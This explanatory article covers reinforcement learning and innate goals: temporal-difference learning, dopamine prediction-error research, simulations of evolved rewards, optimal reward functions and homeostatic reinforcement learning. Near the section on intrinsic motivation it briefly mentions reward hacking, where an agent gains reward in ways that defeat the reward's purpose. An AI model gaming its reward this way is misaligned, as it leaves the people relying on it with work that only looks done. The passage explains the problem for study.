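# How reinforcement learning interacts with innate goals in animals and artificial agents

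## What are reward learning and innate goals?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal that scores how well things are going. The term refers to a family of algorithms in computer science and, more loosely, to the way animals learn to repeat actions that led to good outcomes. An innate goal is any standard for judging outcomes that an agent has before it learns, such as a preference for sweet tastes over bitter ones. Trial and error requires a standard for success, which innate goals can provide. But animals also do many things they didn't learn from reward, and how much of their behaviour reward learning explains is an open question.

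A newly hatched chicken shows the difficulty. It starts to peck within a few hours, without training. Lloyd Morgan (1903), in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, offered young chicks bits of egg and breadcrumb and found their aim fairly accurate from the start, though they tended to strike a little short. According to Hogan (1994), in *Structure and development of behavior systems*, hunger does not affect how a chick pecks until about the third day, and then only if the chick has already pecked and swallowed things. Chicks must also learn what food is, since they peck at edible and inedible things alike when young. From the first day, they learn to connect the look of an object with its taste and its feel in the mouth.

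An animal can be described as a reward-driven learner with a few built-in goals. In this description, evolution supplies hunger, pain and perhaps some others, and the animal learns the rest of its behavior from reward. It can also be described as a mixture of inborn responses, habits, memory, planning and reward learning. The choice between these descriptions matters to engineers as well as biologists because many artificial agents learn from reward, and building more into them before they learn might or might not make them more robust or safer.

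### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning theory divides the world into an agent, which chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At any moment the agent is in a state, which is the information it has about its situation. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward signal. This signal is a single number, positive when something good has happened, negative when something bad has, and in many problems zero most of the time. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

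The reward signal of the moment is a poor guide to action, because the move that matters may come many steps before the payoff. Most reinforcement learning algorithms therefore estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Leaf litter under a bush does not feed a chick that merely stands beside it, yet the place has a high value if scratching there usually turns up seeds. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the simplest form of the rule that learns such values from one step to the next:

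V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward signal it received on the way. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts now. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the agent received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The step size α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much this error changes the old estimate.

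Take a chick, old enough to forage, that walks from a bush to a patch of leaf litter, scratches, and eats a seed, which ends the trip. Let the seed produce a reward signal of 1 and everything else 0. Set α to 0.5, γ to 0.9 and all values to 0. On the first trip the walk from bush to litter changes nothing, since it brings no reward and leads to a place with no value yet. Then comes the seed:

V(litter) ← 0 + 0.5[1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

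On the second trip the walk still brings no reward, but it now leads somewhere worth being:

V(bush) ← 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

The bush has gained value even though the chick has never eaten there. After many trips, V(litter) settles at 1 and V(bush) at 0.9, and the errors shrink to zero. If the chick then finds no seed in the litter one day, the error there is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(litter) falls to 0.5.

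The rule can update an estimate before the final outcome is known. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home, is still in a traffic jam after 25 minutes, and now expects another 25. The estimate for the whole journey can start moving from 30 minutes towards 50 while the commuter is still in the jam.

An agent still has to turn values into behaviour. In the common actor–critic design, one component (the critic) learns values by the rule above, and another (the actor) uses the same error to adjust the policy. Actions become more likely when they produce a positive error and less likely when they produce a negative one. The agent must also sometimes try actions other than the one that currently looks best, or it will never discover better ones.

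### Dopamine as a prediction error

The value update comes partly from experiments on animals. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue along with it. The rats failed to learn about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it every time. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn from a pairing only when the outcome is in some way unexpected. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it from whole trials to successive moments. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this history in detail.

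In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked the temporal-difference rule to the brain by comparing it with recordings from macaque monkeys. The recorded neurons were in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and how their connections strengthen. Between 55 and 80% of these neurons fired more when a reward arrived unexpectedly, or when a cue that predicted reward appeared. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to arrive. These responses match the positive, zero and negative errors in the example of the chick's trips to the litter. This led to the hypothesis that dopamine responses lasting a fraction of a second carry the reward prediction error to the places where the brain stores values and policies.

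Other groups have since found the pattern in several species, using several recording methods. Stronger evidence that the signal drives learning comes from intervention, because a signal could match the equation without playing that role. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have prevented them from learning about. Inhibiting the neurons mimics a negative error. As Dudhabhate and Costa also report, though, dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and many do not behave like prediction errors at all. The pattern is clearest in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Even there, dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple rule predicts no response. Theorists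 can account for this by assuming that value rises more and more steeply near the goal.

Other objections concern what the dopamine signal represents. Peter Redgrave and colleagues argued that dopamine responses begin too early to measure reward, before the animal can look at what has appeared. They proposed that the signal marks any unexpected event and helps the animal discover which events it can cause. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, reply that recordings repeatedly show responses scaled to the size and probability of reward, even if it is unclear how the brain does this so quickly. They grant that a light coming on can also trigger dopamine, and treat such surprises as temporary reinforcers. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different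 informational domains*, found dopamine critical to learning about events that involve no reward, which is hard to explain if the signal is only an error in predicting reward.

A recent experiment challenges the standard account of the learning rate, α. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Total training time was about the same, so the extra trials did not make the first group learn sooner. The standard theory could fit this result by letting α grow with the time between rewards, but it does not explain why α would do so. Burke and colleagues favour a different model, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back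 for its causes.

Other results favour the older account. Qian, Burrell and colleagues varied how reliably a cue went with reward, and found that dopamine followed the prediction errors expected from the animal's beliefs about the task. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on that work, interprets the results as reaffirming the temporal-difference rule. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original hypothesis "probably too simple", which seems fair. Some dopamine neurons carry something close to a reward prediction error, and that error can drive learning, but whether this is dopamine's general function remains unsettled. Even if the hypothesis were entirely correct, it would explain how values change but not why r is 1 for a seed and 0 for a pebble.

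### Kinds of reward and kinds of control

The r in the equation is primary reward, which the agent's design fixes. Secondary reward is value that something acquires by predicting primary reward. Sweetness is a primary reward for a child, and a coin becomes a secondary reward once the child learns that it buys sweets. The bush in the worked example gained its value in the same way. Secondary reward fades unless primary reward keeps following it. A chain of such predictions has to end in something the agent values without having learned to.

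In animals, the boundary between innate and learned rewards is harder to find than the definitions suggest. Eating when hungry is rewarding from birth to death, as Mirolli and colleagues put it, but the sight or even the taste of a particular food may be rewarding because of meals the animal ate long before the experiment.

Pavlovian and instrumental control differ in how a prediction produces behaviour. In Pavlovian control, a predicted good or bad outcome triggers an innate response, whether or not that response helps. In instrumental control, the agent chooses an action because of what it has led to or is expected to lead to. A person whose mouth waters at the smell of a bakery is under Pavlovian control, since salivating does nothing to obtain the bread. Walking in and paying for a loaf is instrumental. Both involve learning. In the Pavlovian case, the person had to learn what the smell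 predicts, but not how to salivate. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) describes the general-purpose Pavlovian responses as approach towards cues for good things and inhibition or withdrawal at cues for bad ones. These responses can compete with instrumental choices and sometimes override them.

Agents also differ in how they arrive at their predictions. Model-free learning stores values built up from experience, as the equation does. Model-based learning builds a model of what leads to what, and computes values from it when the agent faces a choice. If a bridge on the usual route has closed, a model-based driver who hears the news works out another route before leaving home. A purely model-free driver still has a high stored value for the turn towards the bridge, and only bad trips will lower it. However, using stored values takes less time and effort than working through a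 model. Lloyd and Dayan note that the predictions behind Pavlovian responses can be of either kind, so these responses are not necessarily model-free.

### Why the reward signal comes from inside

Animals and robots generate their own reward signals, although diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward coming from the environment. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that the "agent" in these diagrams is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Its "environment" includes the rest of the body and much of the nervous system, which contain the machinery that turns events into reward signals.

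A seed has no numerical reward value of its own, although people ordinarily call it a reward. When a bird eats the seed, receptors in its beak and gut respond, and circuits in its brain convert their activity into a signal that can strengthen or weaken behaviour. The same seed can produce a strong signal in a hungry bird and a weak one in a bird that has just eaten. Barto gives other examples: a pat on the head, water when thirsty, and a memory that comes to mind with no outside trigger. The outside world contributes to some of these and not to others, but the organism generates the signal in every case. Similarly, a robot that earns a point for each can it collects needs a sensor to register the can and a program to award the point.

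The learning component still cannot directly control the conversion. A chick, for example, cannot decide that pebbles are nourishing. If it could set r at will, it would have no reason to look for seeds.

### Four things that can be innate

The way an agent converts events into reward signals embodies its standard for evaluating them, and the phrase "a few built-in goals" refers to this standard. Some innate goals are drives, each tied to one need or interest, such as hunger, company or curiosity. A drive determines which outcomes count as good, but not how to achieve them. Responses, knowledge and the learning rule can also be innate, but they are not goals.

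Ready-made responses are unlearned actions triggered by a stimulus or an internal state. Chickens, for example, clean their feathers by squatting in dust, tossing it with their wings and rubbing it in. In an experiment Hogan describes, two-month-old chicks raised on wire mesh without dust went through these movements in almost the same form and order as birds raised on sand, though cleaner feathers had never rewarded them for it. Lloyd and Dayan call such hard-wired behaviours "pre-specified policies" and note that they are useful in mortal danger, when experimenting could kill the animal. Ready-made responses can also supply the actions that reward learning selects from. When Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes a century ago, they clawed, bit and scratched, as confined cats do, rather than moving at random, and learned which of these actions opened the door.

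Prior knowledge can take the form of expectations or of brain structure that makes some things easier to learn than others. Newly hatched chicks appear to prefer food of certain colours, and Gentle (1985), in *Sensory involvement in the control of food intake in poultry*, cites a study that found peaks in preference for orange and blue. This evidence calls for some caution, because day-old chicks raised in the dark preferred red and blue, and experience with colourless light removed the preference. A bias can therefore be present before any experience with food and still depend on how the chick was raised.

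An agent must also start with at least one way of learning, because it cannot use the value update to acquire the value update. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* locates the comparison of successive values in the brain's fixed wiring. If the mouse results on spacing hold generally, the way learning speed depends on the time between rewards may be innate too.

Two animals could therefore share every innate goal and still begin life very differently. If both feel hunger and dislike bitter tastes, but only one has the peck, the colour bias and a fast learning rule, that one may be feeding itself within days while the other is still learning to use its beak. Observation alone often fails to show which kind of innateness explains a behaviour. A chick that pecks at orange objects might find the sight of orange rewarding, might peck automatically when it sees orange,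 or might expect orange things to be edible. If orange is rewarding, the chick should learn a new action, such as stepping on a pedal, just to see it. If orange only triggers pecking, the chick should not learn to step on the pedal. If the chick expects orange things to be edible, that expectation should weaken once enough of them have turned out to be beads.

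## Why does a learner need goals it has not learned?

A chick cannot learn where to find seeds unless something in it registers finding a seed as good. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin treated it as a "fact of physiology" that animals repeat what gives them pleasure, and that what gives them pleasure is generally good for them. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, object that this assumes the hardest part to explain. Some mechanism in the animal has to produce pleasure in conditions that help it reproduce and pain in conditions that harm it, and the animal cannot have learned all of that mechanism.

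### The regress argument

Learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if something evaluates the changes. If the animal learned this evaluation too, another evaluation must have steered that learning towards good evaluations and away from bad ones. If the animal also learned that one, it needed yet another, and so on without end. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one evaluation must be innate.

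The argument does not cover every kind of learning. An animal could learn that scratching in leaf litter turns up seeds just by noticing that one follows the other, even if seeds did not matter to it. One type of agent in Batali and Grundy's simulations learns a model of its world this way, by comparing the state it predicted with the state that occurred. But a model gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so the agent still needs an evaluation in order to choose. A teacher does not end the regress either, because praise guides only a pupil who already finds praise rewarding or has learned that it leads to something else that is.

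The argument shows only that a learner needs some standard it did not learn. It could have one such standard or many, and they need not be simple or match fitness (reproductive success, or whatever stands for it in a simulation) very closely. The argument also does not settle how much of an animal's behaviour these standards guide, so people who see animals as reward learners and people who see them as mixtures can both accept it.

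An experiment by Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo, in *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*, suggests that a learner can do well with any of many different innate standards. Their simulated agents had to balance a pendulum upright. Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which scored them. Critics usually learn from reward, but Leite and colleagues evolved theirs and kept each one fixed while it trained an actor. In every generation they tested 160 critics, kept the 8 whose actors balanced best, and filled the remaining places with mutated copies. Twenty runs produced critics that scored the same actions very differently from one another and from critics trained in the usual way, but pushed the actors in much the same direction. New actors of the original design ended up with similar results, averaging −239 with evolved critics and −208 with ordinary ones,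 on a task where ideal play scores about −130 and the spread within each group was around 160. However, the evolved critics were worse at training smaller actor networks quickly, and they supplied ready-made values rather than a reward signal.

### Evolving goals and behaviour together

If learning needs innate goals, evolution has to produce them while the behaviour they guide is also evolving. Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated this process in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* and called it evolutionary reinforcement learning. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network converts what the agent senses, including its own health and energy, into a number for how good its situation is. The agent inherits this network's weights, which stay fixed throughout its life. The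 action network converts the same information into a move. The agent also inherits this network's starting weights, but learning changes them.

Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain how the two networks interact. At each step the agent compares its present evaluation, E(t), with the one before, and the difference is its reward signal:

r(t) = E(t) − E(t − 1)

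If the evaluation network gives 0.4 for being three squares from a plant and 0.6 for being two squares away, a step towards the plant produces a signal of 0.2. Learning then makes that move more likely in the same situation, while a step back produces −0.2 and becomes less likely. Agents reproduce if they gather enough energy, without being scored from outside. Their offspring receive mutated copies of the weights the parent was born with, not the ones it learned. An agent whose evaluation network gives high numbers near carnivores will learn to approach them, and will probably leave few offspring.

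Ackley and Littman measured how long populations took to die out when they evolved, learned, or did both. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

In the populations with both evolution and learning, the role of innate goals changed over time. Early on, the genes that made being near food register as good stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for moving towards food varied. The agents were learning to approach food, and they could not have learned this without the goal. Later the pattern reversed. Approaching food had become innate, so the genes for valuing food mattered less and began to vary. Mitchell and Forrest treat this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which animals first survive by learning a behaviour and evolution later makes it innate. Ackley and Littman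 also described a less helpful consequence, "shielding", in which good inherited behaviour can protect bad inherited goals from selection because the agent does well despite them.

The original study came with no code, few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each version, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution survived for 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone for 1,015, and those with evolution alone for 837, the same order as in the original study. Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, slightly longer than populations with evolution alone. Evolution had little time to act in these trials, since Ackley and Littman's long-run effects appeared over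 more than three million steps.

The success of learning alone is harder to explain. Without inheritance, the evaluation networks in those populations were presumably random, so the agents were learning to pursue arbitrary goals. Perhaps a few agents happened to value food or dislike carnivores, and learning let them act on that preference at once. A population counts as surviving as long as one agent is alive, so a few such agents might be enough to sustain it. If so, an innate standard can be useful even when it has not evolved by selection, provided that agents differ in their standards.

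Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if–then rules. These agents survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than the neural agents did with both learning and evolution. So how an agent represented its behaviour mattered more here than evolving its goals.

### Inaccurate goals that work

Ackley and Littman's agents could easily evolve an evaluation because their inputs included health and energy, which determined who lived and who reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such inputs. Each of their three worlds has sixteen numbered states and four actions. Arriving in a state changes the agent's fitness by −1, 0 or +1, but the agent receives only the state's number in binary, which doesn't obviously indicate whether the state is good. As in Ackley and Littman's work, an inherited evaluation network trains an action network. Because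 the agents never receive information about their fitness, only selection over generations can make their evaluations reflect it.

Learning reliably helped in only one of the three worlds. After 200 generations there, agents of the Ackley–Littman type gained an average of 0.58 fitness per action if they met each state 100 times in their lives, and 0.63 if they met it 500 times. Agents with purely innate behaviour gained 0.44. Batali and Grundy attribute the difference to how easily the problem could be divided. In this world it was fairly easy to represent separately which states were good and where each action led, but harder to represent the best action in each state, which depends on both. Evolution could therefore supply the evaluation of states, and agents could learn which actions led to good ones. In the other two worlds, the separate parts were hard to represent compared with the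 best actions themselves, so dividing the problem brought little benefit, and learners still lost fitness through early mistakes. Whether animals benefit from combining innate goals with learning may therefore depend on the world they live in.

Even where learning helped, the evolved evaluations were not very accurate. Their correlation with fitness levelled off at just over 0.7, and giving the agents more time to learn did not raise it. When Batali and Grundy examined individual agents, they found that some of the errors were useful. From state 12, for example, an agent can reach only states 13, 14 and 15. State 13 is harmful, with a fitness of −1, and the other two are neutral. One agent's evaluation network gave 0.005 to state 13, 0.745 to state 14 and 0 to state 15. The score for state 14 is too high for a neutral state, but it helps because the learning rule treats any score above 0.5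 as a success and anything lower as a failure. If the network had given high scores only to states with a fitness of +1, every move from state 12 would have counted as a failure, and the agent could not have learned which state to avoid. Because the network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there and stay out of state 13.

The agents that learned a model of their world also had distorted models. One had an innate bias that merged the sixteen states into eight pairs. Nearly all its predictions were wrong, but the two states in each pair had the same fitness, so confusing them did the agent no harm and left it less to learn.

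Batali and Grundy also tested agents that inherited goals but had to learn their behaviour. Each new agent inherited its evaluation network but started with a random action network. For agents of the Ackley–Littman type, the evaluations became about as accurate as before, but fitness was significantly lower. When agents could inherit both networks, more and more of their behaviour became innate. In one long simulation, newborn agents of generation 400 outperformed agents of generation 20 that had finished learning. In these toy worlds, learners with innate goals but no innate behaviour were at a disadvantage, though Batali and Grundy call their generalisations provisional.

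### The best reward for a particular learner

Evolved goals might be inaccurate only because evolution had not finished improving them. To rule this out, one has to know what the best possible reward would be. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied a definition, which they developed with Jonathan Sorg in a longer paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving out some of the notation, the optimal reward for an agent is

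r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward signal to each situation. The history h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns with r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events within them. "Argmax over r" means the r that gives the highest average fitness.

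To find r*, one tests each candidate reward function in many randomly chosen environments. In each environment, an agent learns from that reward function over its lifetime, and its fitness is measured at the end. The candidate with the highest average fitness is r*. The agent's inner search is for behaviour that brings reward, while the outer search is for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness. The agent has no access to the fitness function F.

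An obvious candidate is a reward that is high exactly when fitness goes up. The definition includes this candidate in the search, so the best reward can never do worse than this one. If the best reward does better, then rewards that don't track fitness exactly can be an advantage rather than a sign of unfinished evolution.

### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four outer corners contain a box. The boxes' positions stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. The agent can move, open a box and eat. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat the food inside. The box then opens fully, and any remaining food escapes. On each step, an open box has a 10% chance of closing, and closed boxes normally hold food. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and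 satisfies the agent's hunger for one step.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each action in each state. Its reward could depend on its hunger and the condition of the boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 such reward functions under two food schedules. In the constant schedule, closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step schedule, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

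The table gives the winning reward functions, along with the best ones that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry.

| Agent's situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: best eating-only reward | Step: best reward | Step: best eating-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
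| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under both schedules, the best reward beat the best eating-only reward because it made opening boxes rewarding. In the constant schedule, half-open boxes have positive values. In the step schedule, their value is negative but still higher than the alternatives, since opening a box raises the reward signal from −0.05 to −0.01. An agent with this reward therefore spends the foodless half of its life learning where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. An agent with the eating-only reward receives −0.01 on each of those 10,000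 steps whatever it does, so its rewards give it no reason to prefer boxes. When food appears, the first agent starts gaining fitness at close to its full rate. The second improves only gradually, because it must first learn that opening boxes leads to food.

An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk between the boxes is usually shorter than that, so an agent does best by going back and forth and eating from both. Agents with the best reward did this, while agents with the eating-only reward tended to wait beside one box until it closed. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but gained less fitness because they did not take the time to eat.

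Even the eating-only rewards in the table include a small penalty for each step the agent is hungry, although hunger does not reduce fitness. Untried actions start with values near zero, so the penalties soon make the actions the agent has already tried look worse than those it has not, which drives it to explore. A reward that was positive for eating and exactly zero otherwise lacked this effect and did far worse.

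The winning rewards encoded what all the environments had in common, which is that food comes from boxes. They could not specify where the boxes were or how to reach them, because the boxes moved from one life to the next, so the agent learned those details for itself. Besides ending a regress, then, innate goals can carry information about the world that would take each learner a long time to discover.

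A second experiment in the longer paper used an agent that plans with a learned model. The agent forages for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, where the agent cannot see it from a distance. The model makes predictions from the current observation alone, which is not enough to locate the worm, so it keeps predicting food where the agent has found it before. Singh and colleagues tested rewards that combined eating with a bonus for doing something the agent had not done recently. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it was 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms, while agents that acted at random ate 60.5. Agents with the best reward, which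 gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, ate 408.7. Their model had the same flaw, but the bonus kept them moving through the corridors.

These experiments show that a learner can end up fitter with a different reward than with one that copies fitness, but they are weaker evidence that evolution would find such a reward. Singh and colleagues used a computer to search a set of rewards they had chosen. They included the novelty bonus because they expected exploration to help, so the experiments do not show that curiosity would arise without being supplied as an option.

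### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Animals could hardly use fitness as a reward signal, because an animal's reproductive success takes much of its lifetime to become clear, and its offspring's success takes longer. The senses supply plenty of information, but *Learning and evolution* notes that this information encodes "only very indirectly" how well an individual is doing.

The agents in the boxes and worms experiments did not have this difficulty, since a reward that copied fitness was available to them at every meal. That reward still did worse than other rewards because the box-openers' lives were generally too short for them to learn the best behaviour and the worm-eaters had a faulty model. Singh and colleagues grant that an agent rewarded for fitness would eventually maximise it, given unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a learning method that always finds the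 best policy. Even then, its fitness over a whole life would depend on how fast it learned as well as on the policy it finally reached. They quote a similar conclusion about human preferences from Samuelson and Swinkels: an agent that fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by simply trying to maximise its number of descendants, but without that understanding it helps to value intermediate things such as food and sex for their own sake.

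A primary reward can keep influencing behaviour because experience does not erase it. Engineers sometimes add temporary hints called "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These are equivalent to giving the agent better starting values, and their influence disappears as it learns. For the box-openers, a hint would have to last through 10,000 steps in which opening boxes achieved nothing. For the worm-eaters, it would have to be permanent, because their planning never improved enough to do without it.

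The same persistence is the drawback of using a proxy for fitness. If food never arrived in the second half of the step schedule, the agent would presumably go on opening empty boxes until it died, because learning that the boxes are empty cannot stop it from finding them rewarding.

Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments suggests that a proxy may have to fit its environment closely. Food was in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, all those that beat the best eating-only reward penalized being thirsty while hungry. The best one set this penalty at 0.04, and only a narrow range around that figure gave any advantage. Under some of the other rewards, agents were thirsty less often but drank so much that they ate too little. The right penalty presumably depends on how quickly thirst returns, and in this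 world the chance was 10% per step. In a hotter world, where thirst returned faster, the innate penalty could be wrong, and the agent could not correct it.

A proxy can also fail in an unchanged environment if it leaves out something that matters. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that chose when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based on energy alone, they learned to mate less, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem.

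Rewards meant to be useful in every environment also have gaps. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) examines several such rewards, including empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent can score well on this measure by staying in one small area where it has many options. Engineers who train agents on a proxy for what they want face a similar problem called reward hacking, where the agent gains reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

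## How do bodily needs set the value of a reward?

In the worked example at the start, a seed produced a reward signal of 1 on every trip, but a real seed is worth less to a bird that has just eaten. Berridge (2018) describes this general pattern, called alliesthesia, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Warmth, for example, is more pleasant to a cold animal, and even seawater becomes rewarding to one that lacks sodium. Standard reinforcement learning theory does not explain this, because whoever builds the model chooses the size of r. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is an attempt to derive r from the state of the body.

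### Reward as a fall in total deficit

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature, blood sugar and salt close to preferred levels, or setpoints. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce bodily needs, and that hunger, thirst and other needs all contribute to a single general drive. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes early experiments that gave the idea of a single drive some support. Animals that had learned a response while hungry kept performing it when they were thirsty instead, and even mild foot shocks could help sustain it. Beyond a certain point, though, one need could no longer substitute for another.

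Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, kept Hull's central idea but gave each need a separate dimension. They describe the body by a list of variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), each with a setpoint h*ᵢ. The total deficit is a single number for how far the body is from all its setpoints:

D(H) = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

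The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers this number. If K is what the outcome adds to each variable, then

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the deficit grows, and Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. If n = 4, m = 2 and only one variable is away from its setpoint, D is the square of the shortfall.

An animal that is 40 units short of energy has a total deficit of 40² = 1,600. Ten units of food reduce the shortfall to 30 and the deficit to 900, so the reward is 700. For an animal only 10 units short, the same food reduces the deficit from 100 to 0, a reward of 100. If this animal ate 30 units instead, it would end up 20 units above its setpoint with a deficit of 400, and the meal would act as a punishment of 300.

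Unrelated needs also affect a reward's value. If the first animal is also 40 units short of water, its total deficit is √(40⁴ + 40⁴), or about 2,263. Eating ten units lowers this to √(30⁴ + 40⁴), or about 1,836, so the food is worth only 427. Real needs compete in this way, and Keramati and Gutkin give the example of hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

The formula also implies that an animal prefers a certain meal to a gamble with the same average size. At a shortfall of 40, ten units of food are worth 700 and twenty are worth 1,200, so an even chance of twenty or nothing is worth only 600 on average. Earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger. They could explain why food matters more to a hungry animal, but not this preference for certainty or the competition between needs. They also imply that a bigger meal is always more rewarding, whereas in the new theory reward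 rises and then falls as the meal gets larger.

### Why collecting reward can keep the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under certain conditions, an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints. Suppose the animal's deficit starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and finally reaches zero. Each reward is the difference between one deficit and the next, so the discounted total is (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) and so on. Collecting the terms gives

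R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting deficit, D₀, so if γ is below 1, it can increase R only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted total of all later deficits.

If γ equals 1, that bracket drops out and the total reward no longer depends on the route. Suppose an animal has a shortfall of 40 units, which is a deficit of 1,600. It might eat 20 units, reducing the deficit to 400, and then eat another 20, reducing it to 0. Or it might let its shortfall grow to 50, a deficit of 2,500, and then eat all 50 units at once. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 1,600, because the later recovery cancels the earlier loss. With γ = 0.9, the first gives 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560, while the second gives −900 + 0.9 × 2,500 = 1,350.

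Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards at all. But their argument depends on how they define reward. If the reward were the negative of the deficit, an animal that didn't discount would still prefer the first route, since its deficit along the way is 400 instead of 2,500. When γ is below 1, the two reward signals favour the same policies. Rewarding the fall in the deficit just gives credit for a meal as soon as the animal eats it. In a review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out the connection with the shaping rewards described earlier.

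The proof also requires that the animal's path end at the setpoint and that its reward signal reflect what outcomes really do to its body. It describes the best policy, which a learner may take a long time to find or never find.

A learner that follows this reward can prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats' temperature fell considerably on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to warm up at the cue, because doing so reduced the total deviation. A system that only corrected existing deficits would not have responded to the cue, because there was no deficit yet. Yoshida and colleagues add that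 the best policy can temporarily make one variable worse. Fever, for example, moves the body away from its normal temperature but helps to end an infection.

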